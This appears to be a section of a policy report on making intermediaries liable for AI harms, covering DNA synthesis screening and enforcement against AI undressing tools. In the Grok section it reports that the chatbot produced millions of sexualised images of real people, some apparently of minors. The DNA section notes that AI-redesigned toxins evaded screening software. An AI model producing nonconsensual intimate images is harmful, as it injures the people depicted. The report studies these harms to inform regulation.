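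Hugging Face hosts small apps, called "Spaces", that run in a web browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined some of the most popular ones in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics. They used a language model to read the apps' code and found that only 3% checked finished images or videos and none checked what users submitted. Some apps may have had protections outside this code. But when the researchers tested the models behind nine prominent image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a clothed person, seven undressed the person.

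Bouchaud and Semenzin then put up their own image-editing apps, which recorded requests but never produced a picture. In one week they received 1,081 different requests. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% involved a minor. The researchers kept no information that could identify users, so they can't say how many people sent these requests.

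Two days after the report, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter in which Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its safeguards. She noted that the company had reportedly called it technically impossible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole site. In August, AI Forensics' update to *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space, an app hosted on the site, can produce nonconsensual nude images. Such testing could be feasible even if the company's claim is true, because testing an app in advance does not require monitoring everyone who uses it.

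Such tests need not be expensive. If each one took a minute on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, testing all 1.5 million Spaces once would cost about $50,000. The site would have to repeat a test whenever an author changed an app, and pay staff to review the results, but most Spaces don't edit images and would not need testing. It therefore looks reasonable to require the site by law to test popular image-editing apps, but not to require it to inspect all of its nearly 3 million models for every possible harm.

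### DNA synthesis companies

DNA orders provide a checkpoint against misuse of biological AI tools. To make a pathogen or toxin from a tool's design, a person normally needs physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. Those companies can refuse a dangerous order no matter who built the tool, even if its developer is anonymous or published the weights years ago.

To screen an order, a company that sells DNA first checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible reason to buy it. Software then compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If it finds a match, a biologist reviews the order, and the company may ask for more evidence, refuse the sale or contact the authorities. Groups such as SecureDNA and IBBIS offer free screening software, so even a small company can afford the automated part.

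Many large gene synthesis companies already screen orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which began in 2009, say they represent about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. But voluntary screening has gaps. In a 2023 test with the FBI's approval, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

AI can also make detection harder. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign known toxins and other hazardous proteins on a computer, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening companies will need to repeat such tests as design tools improve.

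#### The legal position

The United States has relied mainly on conditions for research funding. A 2024 White House framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Funding conditions also don't cover private customers who receive no federal money. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would legally require the companies to screen.

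Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Until the law requires screening, a company that screens can lose customers to one that does not.

DNA synthesis companies meet Kraakman's conditions better than the other intermediaries. They already handle every order, software can do most of the checking, and nobody can copy a DNA molecule over the internet. A customer can still look for a laxer supplier abroad or buy a benchtop machine that makes short pieces of DNA. A good law would therefore also cover the makers of those machines, and governments would have to coordinate their rules.

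### Objections and safeguards

A gatekeeper that faces a fine for helping a wrongdoer, but no penalty for rejecting an honest customer, will reject too many. Suppose a host makes a profit of m from a customer and would pay a fine of F if the customer turned out to be breaking the law. If q is the chance of that, the host saves money by dropping the customer whenever:

q × F > m

If a host made a yearly profit of $60 from each customer and faced a $50,000 fine when a customer caused trouble, it would drop any customer with more than a 0.12% chance of causing trouble. It would turn away a small developer even if it was 99.8% sure the developer was innocent.

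This kind of caution already affects lawful work outside AI. Cole (2026), in *UK Sex Workers Wake Up to Sites Purging Their Content*, describes creators who had believed their videos were legal but saw them disappear after a British ban on some pornography. Amber V (2026), in *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction*, reports that the site acted on "concerns raised by payment processors" and suspended even years-old posts. Civitai's ban was similarly broad. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which someone might have wanted for satire.

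A law can reduce over-removal by punishing a company only if it ignores a specific, credible warning or has no reasonable system for handling such warnings. It can also require companies to give reasons for removals and allow appeals. These steps cause delay, which is more acceptable for a disputed artistic model than for an app that is producing sexual images of children.

#### Private firms as regulators

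Gatekeeper duties also give private companies power that people normally expect a public authority to have. *The New Gatekeepers* explains that a gatekeeper firm writes inspection rights into its contracts and then pressures or punishes those who break the rules. This helps regulators with few staff, but a badly designed system creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

In the Civitai case, payment companies imposed a rule that no legislature had voted on and no court had reviewed, even though no gatekeeper law was in place. If private companies are going to make these decisions anyway, a statute that defines the prohibited conduct and provides for appeals could make those companies more accountable.

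#### Privacy

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, cloud providers would collect home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers from the owners of companies that use their services. This is a modest intrusion for a customer spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run, but it is harder to justify for every student who rents a chip. A large store of identity documents also attracts thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a supplier.

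Scanning requests to a model is more intrusive, because people tell chatbots about their health and relationships. A supplier can limit the intrusion by using software for the first check, showing staff only the flagged cases, and deleting records quickly. A sharing site can avoid most of it by testing apps with its own pictures, as AI Forensics did.

#### A stronger hold for large companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing and also develop AI models. If they had to ask customers about large training runs, they could learn what their rivals were planning. The checks would also cost small cloud companies more per customer, which could push them out of the market. Testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, criticizes dominant firms in general for becoming "de facto private regulators" that can impose terms and fees on smaller businesses.

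Model suppliers have already cut off developers for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a start-up whose programming tool relied on Claude models, less than a week's notice before sharply reducing its access to them. Windsurf had not broken any safety rule, but OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

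A law could forbid companies from using identity checks for commercial purposes, and could require a supplier that cuts off a developer on safety grounds to state which rule the developer broke. It could also exempt small cloud providers that don't have enough chips for a large training run. Open-weight models also protect small developers, since a start-up that can run its own model depends less on any one supplier. They give the same independence to an app maker that a supplier has banned for abuse.

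## What happened when governments acted against AI undressing tools

Undressing tools use AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude image. Most come from small operators who are hard to trace. Since 2024, governments have sued and fined these operators, banned their products and pressured the companies that serve them. Few other small AI developers have faced so many kinds of enforcement, so this case provides unusually good evidence of what each kind achieves.

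### The market

In *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online abuse and extremism, found 181 websites where a visitor can upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexualised picture or video. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, and the most popular one had more than 9 million.

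The 40.1 million figure is a rough estimate from SimilarWeb, a company that models web traffic and had no data for 21 of the sites. Someone who visited three of the sites probably counts three times. The list also includes face-swapping sites and general image editors without adequate safeguards, whose visitors may have wanted something harmless. However, the figure leaves out private groups and tools that ordinary searches don't turn up, because the researchers looked only at the public web. For legal and ethical reasons they never generated an image, and the survey does not estimate how many images people made or how many victims there were.

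ISD concludes that the market seems to have grown since 2023, when the research firm Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors in a month to 34 providers. Growth is likely, but the two totals don't prove it, because ISD's list is more than five times as long as Graphika's. The sites on ISD's list that had data averaged about 250,000 visitors each, compared with about 700,000 for those on Graphika's.

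#### Who runs the sites

Public registration records omitted the owner of 144 of the 181 domains, or 80%. This is weak evidence of bad intent, since many companies that sell domain names now hide every customer's details by default. The company records are more revealing, because none of the 14 companies ISD identified behind the sites had registered solely in a jurisdiction with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites had registrations in both England and Belize, while its terms of service named Estonian law. It also used one company to collect payments and another to provide the service.

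Many of the sites share operators. The researchers examined 28 of the busier sites by hand and found at least 12 groups of sites with identical icon files, five groups that shared an internet address and five matches between contact emails. In three cases the terms of service confirmed that the same business ran more than one site. A shared email address is good evidence of a common operator. Shared internet addresses and icons are weaker evidence, because large hosting companies often put unrelated customers behind one address and sites built from the same template can have the same icon. There are almost certainly fewer operators than sites, but the number of operators is unknown.

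#### Why concentration helps both sides

About 58% of the sites (104) use Cloudflare, a content delivery network, which sits between a site's server and its visitors to speed up page loading and help the site withstand attacks. Another 28 sites use the hosting company Vercel. ISD found no evidence that either company knew of its role.

This concentration gives regulators an opportunity. If Cloudflare refused to serve undressing sites, it would disrupt 104 of them at once, wherever their owners lived. Some sites also share an owner, so an investigator who identifies one operator may be able to act against several sites.

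But an operator that loses its delivery network still has its software and customers. It can often move to another provider quickly because the sites use standard tools designed for rapid deployment. An operator with several sites can also send customers to one that still works. A single takedown may interrupt service only briefly. A longer interruption would require several providers to refuse the same operator, which is the usual difficulty with making gatekeepers responsible.

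Payment firms face a similar problem. The survey detected names, logos or code from Square on 39 sites and from PayPal on 20, but did not check whether those companies processed payments there. A closer check found that some sites passed card payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes it harder for a card company to see what its customers are buying. Pressure from payment firms worked on Civitai because it needed ordinary card payments, but many undressing sites have already prepared to operate without them.

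### Action against the operators

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, brought the first large case in August 2024. He sued the operators of 16 undressing sites under California's law on unfair business practices and laws against non-consensual pornography. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025 his office said ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California. One company settled for $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites.

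Ten out of 16 sites is a good result for a city government, but the ten include some that closed and some that only blocked Californians, and the city did not measure where the sites' users went. Nine months later, ISD easily found 181 sites.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, got a quicker result. In September 2025 it formally warned a British company whose undressing services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. Some of the visitors had made sexual images of Australian schoolchildren. The company faced a penalty of up to A$49.5 million for failing to prevent such material, and by late November it had withdrawn its services from Australia. The regulator also took a user to court, where a judge ordered him to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of several women.

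In Britain, Ofcom fined the operator of one undressing site £50,000 in November 2025, plus £5,000 for not answering a request for information. The main fine was for failing to check visitors' ages, which the Online Safety Act requires of sites that show pornography. The site could have added good age checks and kept making fake nude images of women for adult customers without breaking that rule.

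The fine doesn't seem to have deterred other operators. On 1 April 2026, more than four months later, ISD could still open 163 of the 181 sites from Britain. Two of them verified that visitors were adults, 61 asked visitors to click a button saying they were, and 100 had no age check.

An operator loses little by withdrawing from one country. The ten busiest sites had 161 million visits in the three months to February 2026, of which about 3.1 million came from Britain, so they would lose about 2% of their traffic by blocking British visitors. The true share may be somewhat different because some people disguise their location. Even so, a medium-sized country can often persuade an operator to leave but has little power to make it close. Withdrawal still reduces access for casual users in that country, including teenagers who have never used a VPN.

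### Advertising

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a Hong Kong company in June 2025 to stop it from advertising undressing apps on its platforms. According to the complaint, the company had used at least 170 business accounts to get around Meta's ad reviews. Meta also announced new technology to detect such ads and said it would share information about the apps with other technology companies.

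Ads for undressing sites continued to appear on Meta's platforms. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted at least 11,336 between February 2026 and its audit later that year. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action on 1,616. The removal rate doesn't measure how many people saw an ad before Meta took it down, and these ads reached millions. The share of ads that Meta blocked before anyone saw them would be a better measure, but outsiders can't calculate it because rejected ads never appear in public.

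At least 5,909 of the ads, or 52%, promoted sites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported on and shared with Meta. Meta might have stopped these ads by checking new ones against those sites and publishers. It replied that criminals were adapting their tactics to avoid moderation, which better explains the remaining ads.

Even a perfect advertising ban would leave most website traffic in place. Display ads brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten busiest sites, and links on social media brought 3.6%. More than half of visitors went directly to the site, and another quarter came from unpaid search results. Advertising probably matters more than its share of visits, because someone who discovers a site through an ad may return directly many times. It also brings customers to phone apps, which the website figures exclude.

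Operators also have cheaper ways to promote themselves than paid ads. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times in about five months, many with identical wording. The ten busiest sites received 1.82 million visits from YouTube over three months, about twice as many as from Facebook and Instagram combined. ISD found that some tools rewarded users with credits or a share of sales for bringing in new customers, so a site that loses its paid ads can still have thousands of people promoting it.

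### App stores

Apple and Google both prohibit undressing apps, and they review apps before offering them to the public. In principle, this makes undressing tools much easier to stop in their stores than on the open web. In January 2026 and again in April, the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American watchdog group, tested how well the stores kept these apps out.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
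| --- | --- | --- |
| Apps TTP classed as undressing apps | 47 from Apple, 55 from Google | 18 from Apple, 20 from Google |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
| Removals after the report | More than two dozen by each company | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |

The two columns describe different sets of apps, so they do not show a trend. The April report, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, covered only the top results for seven search terms. The group tested the apps with AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist and found that about 40% of the apps could make the woman nude or scantily clad. The downloads and revenue are lifetime totals for whole apps, many of which also do ordinary face swaps or photo editing, so they greatly overstate how often people used the apps to undress someone.

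In the April tests, both stores also helped undressing apps find customers by showing ads for them in some search results and making automatic suggestions that led to more of them. Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors.

Some developers changed their apps and stayed in the stores. Two apps that had produced topless images in January no longer did so in April, though they would still put a woman in a bikini. This improvement suggests that the threat of removal can influence small developers who want to keep a profitable general-purpose app in the stores.

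The stores then made the obvious apps harder to find. In March 2026, ISD searched both stores for words that undressing apps commonly use in their marketing and found many apps. The same searches in June returned none.

San Francisco put further pressure on the companies in July. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that Chiu demanded the removal of eight apps from Apple's store and five from Google's. He now had a stronger law, in force since January, that allows civil penalties against companies that knowingly facilitate deepfake pornography or recklessly help someone make it. A supplier that keeps serving such a site more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it is presumed to be acting knowingly. According to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), the letters gave the companies 28 days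 to contact the city, and Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

Undressing apps may have remained available after June, even though searches for them that month returned nothing. In October Apple explicitly banned undressing apps that pose as ordinary ones. In early November *Wired* reported on a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes (Sherman, 2026, *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*). Sherman, who campaigns for legal action against the stores, points out that Apple's earlier rules already prohibited these apps.

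The discovery of the 400 apps shows that searching for forbidden words can miss disguised apps. To catch them, a store has to test what an app produces, as TTP did. The discovery does not prove that developers moved to the stores after the removals, because some of the 400 may have been there all along under innocent names.

### Grok

The most widely reported case involved xAI, a large company that had signed the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU code. Those agreements mainly cover catastrophic dangers such as weapons and loss of control, and they did not prevent xAI's chatbot, Grok, from becoming an undressing tool.

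Grok is built into the social network X, where anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask the chatbot to change her clothes. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to alter a woman's clothing or appearance, mostly from late December to 11 January. The total includes non-sexual requests and requests that Grok refused. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That estimate includes pictures of people in underwear and swimwear as well as nudes.

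Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. On 9 January xAI limited image editing on X to paying users, and on 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people. Requests for such images fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and by March Grok seemed to have stopped fulfilling them. When Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report, the app refused to remove women's clothes from uploaded photographs.

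No measure against the small operators has had such a fast and clear effect. Governments knew whom to pressure, and once xAI decided to act, it could change the product for every user at once. The company's size made enforcement easier but did not reduce the harm, since Grok had reached far more people than most small tools could.

The fix did not reach every product built on Grok. A small developer in Tokyo sold a chat app that used Grok to edit images, and in TTP's April tests the app produced a topless picture of a clothed woman. The developer said he had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings. A company that fixes its own app may therefore leave the same ability available to developers who build on its model, some of whom don't know they have it.

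The legal consequences for xAI are still developing. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026 over Grok's sexualised images.

### The new laws

The first cases relied largely on laws about unfair business practices, pornography or age checks. Legislatures have since written rules for fake intimate images, and these rules differ in who they apply to.

| Law | When it applies | Toolmaker | User | Platform |
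| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing offence since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 | No specific duty | Must not publish or threaten to publish the images | Must remove a reported image within 48 hours |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creation offence since 6 February 2026 | No specific duty | Must not create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent | No specific duty |
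| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Became law on 29 April 2026; parts start later | Must not supply an undressing tool | Further offences for creating or soliciting sexual deepfakes | Must remove a reported image within 48 hours |
| EU AI Act prohibition | Since 2 December 2026 | Must not offer an undressing tool or a system without adequate safeguards | Must not use AI for this purpose, except that private use falls outside the Act | No specific duty unless it also supplies or uses the AI system |

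The Take It Down Act deals with images after someone has made them. An American operator of an undressing site does not break it merely by offering the tool, nor does a customer who keeps the picture private. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty and can seek a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, even for a first offence. The 48-hour removal deadline starts only when the victim has found the image and reported it.

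British law goes further, because it applies to anyone who makes or requests an image, even if nobody else sees it. The new offence of supplying an undressing tool would fill the gap in Ofcom's case, where the regulator could punish only the missing age checks. But the government does not appear to have announced when the offence will take effect, so it can't yet have affected the market. Prosecuting overseas operators will also be at least as hard as fining them.

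#### How the EU prohibition works

The European Union added its ban to the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The ban has no threshold for compute, revenue or users. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it applies to a toolmaker in either of two situations:

- The system's purpose is to make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material.
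- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The second situation is more useful for reaching small developers. An operator can no longer escape the ban by calling an undressing tool a photo editor, because a regulator only has to test what the tool does and whether its safeguards work. The Tokyo developer's ignorance would not have been a defence if his app had been on sale in Europe after the ban began. He might have complied by installing a good filter. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists options for this, such as blocking certain requests, checking finished pictures and limiting what users may do.

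The EU's ban covers fewer images than many people would expect. Intimate parts include genitals and exposed breasts and buttocks, but the recitals exclude realistic pictures of partly nude adults that show none of these. Many of the requests to Grok were for pictures of people in bikinis, which would often fall outside the EU's definition. The two phone apps that switched from nudes to bikinis could also be lawful under it. Lawmakers had a reason to exclude such pictures, since a broader ban could have covered clothes-shopping apps and some art.

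Private users are also largely outside the AI Act, because its definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate therefore falls under national criminal and privacy law. An EU directive requires every member state to criminalise making and publicly sharing such images, but governments have until June 2027 to do so.

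Euronews (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and powers to take products off the market. Small firms face the lower of the two limits, so an undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would be fined at most €140,000. For most of these operators, losing access to Europe is therefore probably a greater threat than the fine.

#### The first days of the ban

The ban had little immediate effect on the largest sites. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) describes a check that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did for Green members of the European Parliament. Nine of the ten leading sites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December. The tenth, whose terms named Estonian law, appeared to be down. It may be the same busy site that ISD had traced to England and Belize.

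Companies had known about the deadline since July, though one afternoon is too short to judge a law. Some of the countries that have to enforce the ban were still not ready. *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it. Austria had still not named an authority almost 16 months after the deadline for doing so (APA-OTS, *Schilling/van Sparrentak/Grüne*, 2026). Germany is better prepared. Its network regulator, which now also supervises AI, received more than 40 new posts for this work (Köver, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026).

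The EU has more economic power over the sites than Britain or Australia. The leading sites had over 38 million visits in October 2026, and more than 6 million of them, about 16%, came from the EU. An operator would be less willing to lose that share than the 2% that comes from Britain. If the authorities can credibly threaten to block the sites, some operators might prefer to add safeguards, although doing so would leave a site that offers only fake nudes without a product.

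The European Commission is also approaching the problem through large companies. It sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about how they prevent the spread of undressing tools. This may not be enough, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), because the EU's strictest platform rules apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small sites, many of them offshore. The paper recommends extending duties to hosts, payment firms and companies that register domain names.

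### Software on a user's own computer

Someone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight image model at home, without a website, an app store or a payment. ISD found online communities that help people do this, and concluded that the activity is largely invisible to platforms and unaffected by pressure on payment companies. Filters like the ones xAI added don't stop it either, because the requests never reach a company's servers.

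Criminal law still applies to the user. In Britain, making such an image is an offence wherever the software runs. But the police will usually learn about it only if the user shares the picture, boasts about it or comes under investigation for something else. Fear of prosecution may deter some people, but there is no public data on how many.

The EU ban could apply to anyone who adapts and distributes the software. Köver explains that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the modified system. That is much stricter than the EU's one-third rule for general-purpose models, which such a small change would not trigger. It is somewhat unclear whether the ban covers people who publish only a model's weights, because it applies to AI "systems" and the Act normally treats a model as one component of a system.

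The civil society group AlgorithmWatch warned lawmakers against making open-source developers liable for every misuse by others, and the final text partly reflects this concern. It requires developers to take corrective measures that are reasonable for their system, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* says that regulators should take an open-source release into account.

Running software at home takes more effort than uploading a picture to a website, so measures against websites and apps still protect people from the many casual users. They do much less against determined users. Someone without the skill or equipment can also ask another person to make the image. On one anonymous forum board, 43% of the posts ISD collected were explicit requests of this kind.

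### Whether access has fallen

The strongest evidence of reduced access comes from Grok, where independent tests found that the main app had stopped undressing people. The withdrawals from Australia and California also made particular services harder to access there. In the app stores, removals and redesigns left fewer openly advertised apps, but disguised apps still offered undressing. Signs of displacement are clearer on messaging services. ISD identified at least 36 undressing bots on one service, and earlier reporting found that new bots quickly replaced those the service removed. Some bots gave users backup links in advance.

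Traffic to the largest websites may have fallen too. ISD's ten busiest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month in the winter of 2025–26, while the leading sites in the Agora study had about 38 million in October 2026, which would be a drop of roughly 30%. But the two lists may contain different sites, and visitors could have moved to smaller sites, apps or software on their own computers. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to track a fixed list of sites and record new ones every month, before and after each enforcement action.

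Even reliable traffic figures would not measure how many people the tools harm. When Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, they found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Manipulated images of eight were still online. Another 22 had pages that placed a link to an undressing tool beside their name, biography or portrait. The links invited visitors to make an image but are not evidence that anyone did. Most victims are not politicians, and researchers have no list of their names to search for. No one has measured how the American and British removal rules affect these victims, or how many images people make and never publish.
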